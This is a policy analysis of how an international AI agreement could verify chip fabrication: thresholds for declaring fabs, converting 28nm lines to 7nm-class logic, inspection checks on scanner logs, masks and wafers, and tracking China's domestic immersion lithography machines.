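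Records of immersion machines are already becoming less complete. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 percent. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own immersion machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei is funding the suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC, and that the flagship Chinese machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

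Ahn, however, had not heard of any Chinese ArF machine being used for mass production at a fab. Both accounts could be true, since building machines is easier than getting a fab to rely on them. Either way, a count based on ASML's shipments will miss more machines each year, so states would have to report the machines themselves.

### What a lower threshold costs

Covering China's 7nm-class fabs would add little burden for other states, because nearly all their 7nm-class sites also have EUV and would have to be declared anyway. Intel's plant in Israel is the main exception. The burden would become serious if the threshold also covered older immersion fabs, because their owners would face paperwork and visits over advanced logic they don't make.

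Chipmakers would probably worry most about trade secrets. A fab's recipes, yields and customer list would be very valuable to its competitors, and some inspectors would come from those competitors' home countries. No government seems to have said publicly whether it would disclose fab data under an AI agreement, so the best evidence comes from disputes about other rules.

The World Semiconductor Council (2026) brings together the industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In its June statement, it asks governments to let process data, chip designs and chemical formulations cross borders without duties or customs procedures. The request is about trade, but it shows that companies already send such data abroad when they control who receives it.

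The council's members also report greenhouse gas emissions and safety records, but publish them only as totals for many fabs. Totals protect each company but would be nearly useless for an AI agreement, because nobody could tell whether a fab was missing. However, the associations have agreed on common formulas and a standard template for water use, so Chinese, Taiwanese and American chipmakers can settle on shared definitions when the subject is uncontroversial. The statement also calls for better data and "effective information sharing" about supply chains.

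Governments have been more cautious about each other's requests. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers worldwide about their inventories, orders and customers to understand a chip shortage. South Korea's government raised concerns about trade secrets, and TSMC and Samsung replied without giving details of individual customers. Governments have also exchanged information on 42 chip subsidy programs, according to the World Semiconductor Council, but they disagree about what counts as a support program and had not scheduled a workshop on this for 2026. Both cases concern economic policy, but they suggest that states will hand over equipment lists more readily than customer lists, and that vague definitions can stall an exchange even after it has started.

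China has a particular reason to be reluctant to declare its fabs. US export controls are stricter for fabs that make advanced chips, so declaring that a line makes 7nm-class logic would also give the United States evidence for cutting off the line's equipment and spare parts. China would probably want a promise that other members won't use declarations this way, or an end to the controls. The inspectorate could keep each fab's data confidential, but the United States would help oversee the inspectorate, and China may not trust the United States to leave the data alone.

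States with only older fabs have less at stake in AI and might stay out of the agreement. The MIRI draft's limits on sales to non-members give them some reason to join. Singapore or France would probably rather file a declaration than lose access to accelerators, but they might decide differently if joining meant permanent inspectors in a plant that makes chips for car brakes.

The supply of inspectors is also limited. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at a monitored missile plant. If each fab needed 20, working in shifts, twenty 7nm-class fabs would require 400 inspectors and a hundred immersion fabs would require 2,000. Nearly all of them would be specialists whom chipmakers also want to hire.

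### A two-level declaration

One compromise is to ask for a full declaration from fabs with a 7nm-class process and a short equipment return from all other logic fabs with immersion machines. The contents could look like this:

| | Full declaration | Short equipment return |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, owner, floor plan | Address, owner |
| Machines | All lithography machines, plus key etching and deposition tools | Model and serial number of each immersion machine |
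| Process | Wire pitch and transistor type of every process | Finest wire pitch in production |
| Output | Wafers started, scrapped and shipped each month | Maximum wafers a month |
| Products | Die size and type of each design, and where the wafers go | General type, such as car or phone chips |
| Changes | New processes and planned expansions | Machines bought, sold, moved or upgraded |

The short return requires little secret information. SEMI already sells a database of individual fabs' capacity, product type and process for as little as $4,900, though it relies partly on estimates. The return would add the machines' serial numbers, but a competitor would learn almost nothing from them.

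A yearly declaration would go out of date quickly. Between early June and its third-quarter edition, SEMI updated its entries for 163 of the 424 fabs and lines and added 14. Many of those changes probably concern spending plans, but quarterly declarations would still be safer, with a separate notice whenever an immersion machine moves.

The compromise also needs few extra inspectors. If five inspectors spent one week a year at each of 80 older fabs, that would take 400 working weeks, or about nine full-time inspectors in addition to the 400 inspectors at the 7nm-class fabs. Full monitoring of the same 80 fabs would take 1,600 inspectors.

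A two-level threshold would work much better politically than an EUV-only one. China would have three to eight fabs in the upper level, the United States perhaps five, and Taiwan about the same. China would also file more short returns than most members because it has many older immersion fabs, but so would Taiwan and Japan.

Even a full declaration would not include yields and recipes, so inspectors would know how many wafers left a fab but not how many working dies were on them. Across the range of yields plausible for SMIC, the number of working dies per wafer varies almost fourfold. Inspectors could follow the wafers to the packaging plant and count the working dies there, which is less intrusive than asking the fab for its yield.

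The short return would leave much more unseen because it doesn't record what is on the wafers. Inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its lithography machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but the estimate would be very high. At its theoretical top speed, a single immersion machine could expose 30,000 7nm-class wafers a year, enough for more than 170,000 H100-equivalents if the fab had the process and the rest of the equipment. Inspectors could therefore use the return to identify the fabs with the most potential, but not to rule any out.

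The compromise fails for 16nm-class fabs. They would file only the short return, but even a small fab could make enough new 12nm accelerators for a training run of 10^26 operations within a month, and no wafer count would reveal this.

Moving the upper level down to the 16nm class would fix this and add roughly ten fabs, two companies and no new states. If resident inspectors at those ten fabs would be too expensive, the fabs could at least account for their wafers and designs. The expansion would be small compared with covering all immersion fabs, and lines at 28nm and older would still file the short return.

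The 28nm lines would remain a gap if the agreement banned runs of 10^24 operations, because a 28nm fab could make the chips for such a run from fewer than 100 wafers, and a short return wouldn't reveal so few. Parties that want a limit that low would have to ask 28nm fabs for wafer accounts too, or rely on the data center inspections to find the chips.

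## Checking declarations and finding convertible lines

A logic fab with an EUV machine almost certainly makes leading-edge chips or soon will. A DUV immersion machine is much weaker evidence of advanced production. Chinese fabs make their 7nm chips mainly on ASML's Twinscan NXT:1980i, according to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*, but plenty of ordinary 28nm fabs own the same model.

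If the agreement covers every fab with an immersion machine, finding one is still enough to show that a fab must be declared. But inspectors also need to know which declared fabs make advanced logic now and which could switch to it. A fab that files only the short equipment return has a good reason to understate what it can do.

### What a 28nm line has to change

A 28nm line with immersion machines already has the equipment that is hardest to buy, but its operator would have to change most of the process around those machines to make 7nm-class logic.

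| | 28nm line | 7nm-class line without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Flat | Fins, with new steps to etch them, insulate them and grow the material at their ends |
| Masks | 30 to 40, mostly one per layer | About 78, with several for each of the tightest layers |
| Deposition | Few or no spacer films | Very even spacer films for SADP and SAQP |
| Etching | Fewer steps, wider features | Many more steps, and machines that can cut narrow trenches cleanly |
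| Metrology (measurement) | Alignment checks on a few critical layers | Checks of alignment and line width after each added exposure |
| Process knowledge | A mature recipe | A new recipe, which engineers must tune until enough dies work |

Chinese fabs can buy much of their etching and deposition equipment at home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the domestic share above 40 percent in 2025, compared with 25 percent for metrology equipment. An unexpected order for foreign metrology equipment may therefore be a better warning sign than an order for etchers, which a fab could buy locally without anyone abroad noticing.

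SMIC's move from 14nm to 7nm gives a rough idea of how long a conversion takes. It took two years, according to TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. SMIC already knew how to make fins, so a 28nm fab that had to work everything out alone would probably need longer.

The closer match is Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai, which makes 22nm and 28nm chips. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) reported that research on 7nm began there in 2025 and that Hua Hong planned to process a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. That would be one to two years from research to production, depending on when in 2025 the research began. Reuters couldn't determine how Hua Hong had done it, but three of its sources said Huawei was collaborating on the process. If SMIC also licensed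 its recipes to Hua Hong, as STEEL Team and colleagues report, Fab 6 had about as much help as a converting fab could get.

The cost is harder to estimate. Hua Hong planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for upgrades and research at the business that runs Fab 6, but some of that money may be unrelated to 7nm.

A state that planned ahead could go faster. It could tune the recipe at a declared 7nm fab, buy the extra equipment gradually for a 28nm line, and convert the line only when it wanted the chips. Even then, a wafer that needs about 80 masks typically spends around three months in the fab. Quarterly declarations and a couple of visits a year would give inspectors some chance of noticing the conversion before many wafers came out, but little time to resolve a dispute about it.

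### How much capacity a conversion costs

Going by mask counts alone, a 7nm-class wafer needs slightly more than twice as many exposures as a 28nm wafer. Most of the extra exposures are done on immersion machines, so those machines are a tighter limit. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that a DUV-only fab must double or quadruple the exposures on the dozen or so most critical layers, which comes to 24 to 48 immersion exposures per wafer.

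Suppose a 28nm process uses immersion for 10 layers. A line with just enough immersion machines for 20,000 such wafers a month can make 200,000 exposures a month. After conversion, at 24 to 48 exposures per wafer, it could process between 4,200 and 8,300 wafers a month, roughly 60 to 80 percent fewer.

Few commercial fabs would accept that loss without a subsidy or an order from the government. But the low end of the range is still close to the 5,000-wafer example line. A converted fab would produce few working dies in the first months, since a new process starts with a poor yield.

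### Wafer bridges and convenient neighbors

A wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings, connects two of SMIC's fabs. Patel and colleagues say the two share one continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab, but US export rules treat them as two. One building makes advanced logic and is on the Entity List, the US list of restricted buyers. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import equipment that the first building can't.

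Other fabs have no bridge between them but are suspiciously close together. Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride startup, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker in Huawei's network. Unlike PXW, Pengjin wasn't on the Entity List. Pensun, another unlisted company, was building a fab next to a SMIC site in Shenzhen.

Patel and colleagues plainly believe that these neighbors share equipment. Their public evidence is mostly satellite images and ownership links, which show that sharing would be easy but not that it has happened. An agreement shouldn't depend on proving it. A drafter could write:

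*Buildings count as one fab if unfinished wafers can pass between them by an enclosed route, or if the same owner controls them and they are within two kilometers of each other. The strictest reporting duty for any of the buildings applies to all of them.*

This would catch the SMIC pair. It might miss Pengjin and PXW, because lawyers could argue for years about who controls a startup. So inspectors should also have the right to visit any cleanroom within a few kilometers of a fab that makes 7nm-class logic, whoever owns it.

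Patel and colleagues go further and want export officials to treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because they assume nobody can control how a fab uses a machine once it is in the country. That makes sense for a government that can't inspect the fabs. An agreement with inspectors can be less sweeping, as long as the state reports every transfer of equipment or unfinished wafers between sites.

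Fab 6 shows why a declaration has to cover what a fab can make as well as what it sells. In late 2025 Hua Hong could truthfully have declared it as a 22nm and 28nm fab, since those were its only products. By March 2026 the Chinese chip designer Biren was using the fab's 7nm line for a prototype. A better form would require fabs to report the most advanced process that they sell, are testing, have a license for, or have the equipment to run. Hua Hong would then have had to report the 7nm work when the research began.

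### Old machines with new parts

Chinese fabs have also improved the immersion machines they already own. Export rules allow ASML to maintain these machines but not to improve them much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relays a Financial Times report, fabs have bought wafer stages (the moving tables that position the wafer), optical parts, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some parts come from machines that other companies dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install the parts.

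The article gives no before-and-after measurements, so it is unclear how much the machines improved. Better stages and sensors should mainly help with overlay.

Inspectors would struggle to tell an upgrade from a repair, because the paperwork can look the same whether a fab replaces a worn stage with the same model or with a newer one that may improve the machine. This is another reason not to base the threshold on overlay. But an upgrade still affects what the fab can make, so the fab should report any replacement of a stage, lens, sensor or control system, and inspectors should be able to repeat the overlay test.

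### An inspection in order

Inspectors would start with the lithography machines, or scanners, walking through the cleanroom with the declared list and comparing each machine's model and serial number with the maker's records. They could use the list to put an upper bound on the fab's output, but not to tell what the machines are printing. The fab would give up little secrecy by sharing the list, since ASML already has most of the information, although a competitor could learn something from it about the fab's expansion plans.

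Serial numbers are easy to fake on smaller equipment. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen describes smugglers who heard an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of Nvidia servers they had already sent to China, and stuck the copies on other equipment. A lithography machine is much harder to replace with a dummy, but one rebuilt from salvaged parts could carry the serial number of a machine the fab claims to have scrapped. Inspectors should also check the serial numbers on the lens, stage and laser, and visit linked sites on the same day.

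The next check is the ratio of etching and deposition machines to scanners, because a fab that uses SAQP needs more of this equipment for each scanner. But the ratio can easily mislead. A fab may have a high ratio without using SAQP because it bought spare etchers before a price rise, or a low ratio despite using SAQP because it keeps some etchers in the building next door. The ratio also barely changes at a fab that relies on litho-etch-litho-etch, which adds exposures and etches together. Declaring the ratio would also reveal some of the fab's process strategy, which competitors would like to know.

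Exposures per wafer are more informative. Scanners log each wafer they expose, and dividing the total number of exposures by the number of wafers shows whether the fab is using far more exposures than its declared products need. Sharing these logs would reveal the fab's production volume and how often it has to redo a layer. A cheat could inflate the figure from the start by running useless exposures on 28nm wafers, so that later 7nm work would look normal. The wasted machine time might not deter a government. The cheat could also edit the logs, so inspectors would want their own tamper-evident counters on the machines.

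Inspectors could also check the masks. A 28nm product with 75 masks needs an explanation, and so does a group of masks that all belong to the same layer. This is probably the most sensitive check, because a full mask set contains the customer's entire chip design. Inspectors could limit how much of the design they see by counting the masks and reading their labels, and opening one only if something looked wrong. However, masks are only about 15 centimeters square, so a fab could carry a secret set out of the building in a few boxes before the visit. Records from the companies that make masks would help, unless the fab makes its own.

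Wafer records track each batch through every step, from blank disc to finished chips, and would show inspectors how many wafers the fab started, scrapped and shipped. They also contain the recipe and often the yield, which chipmakers least want to share. A cheating fab could keep a second set of books or record good wafers as scrap. To catch this, inspectors could compare the records with purchases of blank wafers and chemicals, and insist on seeing the scrap.

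One way around the secrecy problem is to let a third party read the records. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey from Oxford, recommends neutral third parties and methods of sharing data that keep the details private. A third party could, for example, compare the declared and actual number of steps and tell the inspectorate only whether they match. The survey is mostly about preventing tampering with chips during production, but its main finding, that no single technique gives enough protection, applies here too. It therefore recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

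Finally, inspectors would cut through sampled dies and examine them under an electron microscope, as the N+3 teardown did. If they found fins and a 40 nm wire pitch, it would be very hard for the fab to deny making advanced logic. Inspecting a chip already on sale would reveal almost nothing that competitors couldn't learn by buying one and cutting it open. The result is worthless if the fab chooses the dies, so inspectors have to pick wafers themselves from the whole line, including those in storage.

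### A 28nm declaration that doesn't add up

Suppose a fab declares 20,000 wafers a month of a 28nm chip for car controls. Its recipe has 35 masks, 10 of them for immersion machines. The immersion logs should therefore show about

20,000 × 10 = 200,000 exposures

plus perhaps 10 percent for test wafers and layers that engineers had to redo. The inspectors find 330,000, or 16.5 per declared wafer.

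If some of the 20,000 wafers are really 7nm-class, each might take 36 immersion exposures, the middle of the 24 to 48 range. That is 26 more than the declared product needs. The number of hidden wafers would be

130,000 / 26 = 5,000 a month

At 5.8 H100-equivalents per wafer, these wafers would supply 29,000 H100-equivalents a month. The wafer estimate is rough, and it falls to 3,400 a month if each wafer needs 48 exposures or rises to 9,300 if each needs 24.

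There might be an innocent explanation. The fab may have had to redo many faulty exposures that month, or it may be testing a new product that needs double exposures on a few layers. The inspectors would ask for the log by layer and mask. When engineers redo a faulty exposure, they strip off the coating and use the same mask again, whereas multipatterning uses different masks. If the log shows three or four masks for one wiring layer, redone exposures can't explain it, and the inspectors would ask to see those masks and to cut open a die.

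This method works well for detecting a converted line but can easily miss a small batch. The 10 percent allowance is 20,000 exposures, which could hide about 770 wafers of 7nm-class chips a month, enough for 4,500 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only 170 wafers, which would raise the month's exposures by about 2 percent.

Random samples can do better if there are enough of them. When a fraction f of the wafers is hidden advanced logic, the chance that a sample of n wafers includes at least one is

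P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 20,000 wafers included 5,000 hidden ones, inspectors who sampled ten wafers would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one hidden wafer. If there were only 170 hidden wafers, sampling a hundred would give inspectors a 57 percent chance, and they would need to sample about 350 for a 95 percent chance.

No fab would let inspectors cut up 350 wafers a month. But fabs routinely measure the lines on unfinished wafers by photographing them from above with electron microscopes, without ruining the wafers. Inspectors could use such images for most of the sample and cut only the wafers that look wrong. The images would have to be taken before later layers cover the layers with the tightest lines.

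### Fabs that nobody declares

These checks only help with fabs that inspectors know about. The best place to start looking for others is the equipment makers' records. ASML sold 98.7 percent of immersion machines in 2024 and Nikon sold the rest, according to market data in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). The figure in Fedasiuk and Torres's paper is 90 percent, but either way, a few companies' records would cover almost every immersion machine sold that year.

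Nobody has published a full count of the DUV machines already in China. According to the forecast, China imported about 180 from 2021 to 2024, while Fedasiuk and Torres put the existing immersion fleet at several hundred. Both could be right, since many machines arrived before 2021. A fab the size of the example line needs only about five, so a state could equip one with machines that these totals miss. The agreement should require the machines' manufacturers to hand over complete delivery lists, including old and resold machines, and each state to account for every entry.

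Service records are more current. Fedasiuk and Torres report that immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does it on site in China. Each visit confirms where a machine is. If requests to service a machine stop, either it is no longer running or someone else is maintaining it.

US policy may eliminate this source of information. Fedasiuk and Torres want to stop ASML from servicing machines that can make near-frontier chips, and the MATCH Act would ban such servicing at SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and two Chinese memory makers. A ban would probably hurt Chinese production, but it would also send ASML's engineers home and leave the machines to independent mechanics, whose records inspectors could not rely on. Parties to an agreement would do better to allow servicing on the condition that the maker reports each machine's location and any major new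 parts.

Suppliers can also act on a warning. In May 2026, two months after the news about Fab 6, DIGITIMES reported that the US Commerce Department had sent "is-informed" letters to several major equipment makers over Hua Hong's 7nm work. The department uses these letters to notify a company that specific exports need a license.

Teardowns of products on sale are reliable but slow. TechInsights identified SMIC's first 7nm chip perhaps a year after it went on sale. If a state kept its accelerators in its own data centers, analysts couldn't buy one to take apart. Teardowns are therefore more useful for catching a declared fab that has understated its process than for finding a secret one.

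Satellite images can reveal a new fab, because cleanrooms are large and need a lot of power, water and gas. Patel and colleagues used such images to locate the neighboring fabs in Huawei's network. But satellite images don't show whether a line is 28nm or 7nm, and if a line is converted inside an existing building, delivery trucks may be the only sign visible from above.

Insiders gave the earliest public warning about Fab 6. Four people told Reuters about the 7nm process before the line was in volume production and before anyone could buy a chip to cut open. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work and could be used to verify claims about chip production. Fab 6 was a fairly easy case because it was a commercial project, and people at Huawei, Biren and an equipment supplier may have known about it. A secret military fab would have fewer outside partners,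 and its employees would risk much more by talking. The agreement could at least protect whistleblowers and offer to resettle them abroad.

### What is known about China's own immersion machines

Tracking through ASML works only for machines that ASML made. In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

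The next day, Potkin's Reuters report *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The name came from one anonymous source, who also said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

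It isn't clear how many companies are involved. Potkin's source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup with links to Huawei, and company records list both at the same address. But TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* relays a September report that treats Yuliangsheng as a separate manufacturer and says it expected to make 12 DUV machines by the end of the year. The five and the 12 could be different machines, or two counts of the same program's machines.

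Corporate records confirm only that Aishengna exists, that two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023, and that it has 7 billion yuan of registered capital. None of the companies has confirmed the machines. According to Tom's Hardware, nobody had shown one in public or published its speed or overlay as of August. But SMIC is probably testing Chinese immersion machines, since several news organizations have reported this from their own sources. There is no public evidence that any fab uses them to make chips for sale, and TNW reports that SMIC and other fabs still use ASML's machines for production.

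The machines also seem to be many years behind. The bank UBS put Chinese lithography at about ASML's 2004 level, while AI Futures Project compares the Yuliangsheng prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. After 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a machine capable of 7nm, and TSMC took eleven to start 7nm production. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for large-scale Chinese use at 7nm. A second method, based on the history of China's older lithography company SMEE, gives 2032 to 2038.

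These dates are a starting point, and AI Futures Project lists reasons why China could be faster. Chinese engineers can take ASML's machines apart, hire its former staff and skip the approaches that failed, and AI systems may speed up some of the research. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often calibrate a domestic tool by placing it beside a Western one and running the same experiments on both. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030.

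Even the earliest of these dates is too late for an inspectorate to use, because all of them are for machines good enough for commercial production. A new accelerator on a 12nm process would need at most about 170 wafers to match 1,000 H100s, or about 9,200 exposures at 54 per wafer. A poor machine exposing only 50 wafers an hour could finish them in about eight days of running time. A 12nm process also tolerates worse overlay than a 7nm one. The state would first have to develop a process that worked on such a machine, which could take years, but it could do much of that work on ASML machines.

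Five machines a year is far fewer than the roughly 130 immersion systems that ASML ships, but it is about as many as the example line needs. One year of Chinese production could therefore equip an undeclared fab, and none of the machines would appear in ASML's records. The machines will also have buyers, because since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

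For now, inspectors could instead use foreign suppliers' records to track some of the parts. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly use Zeiss lenses, which may come from the secondary market in China. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton dominate the market for light sources. According to Tom's Hardware, many other critical components come from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026 to about five machines. But Huawei is paying for Chinese replacements for the lenses and light sources, and the suppliers' records will be less useful once those replacements work.

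The agreement should therefore require lithography makers, as well as fabs, to file declarations. A maker would report the serial number, buyer and destination of each immersion machine before it left the factory, and list the machines it had already sent out for testing. Inspectors could also watch the factory gates. This would be much easier than watching a fab's gates, because immersion machines are large and China probably has only one or two plants that assemble them.
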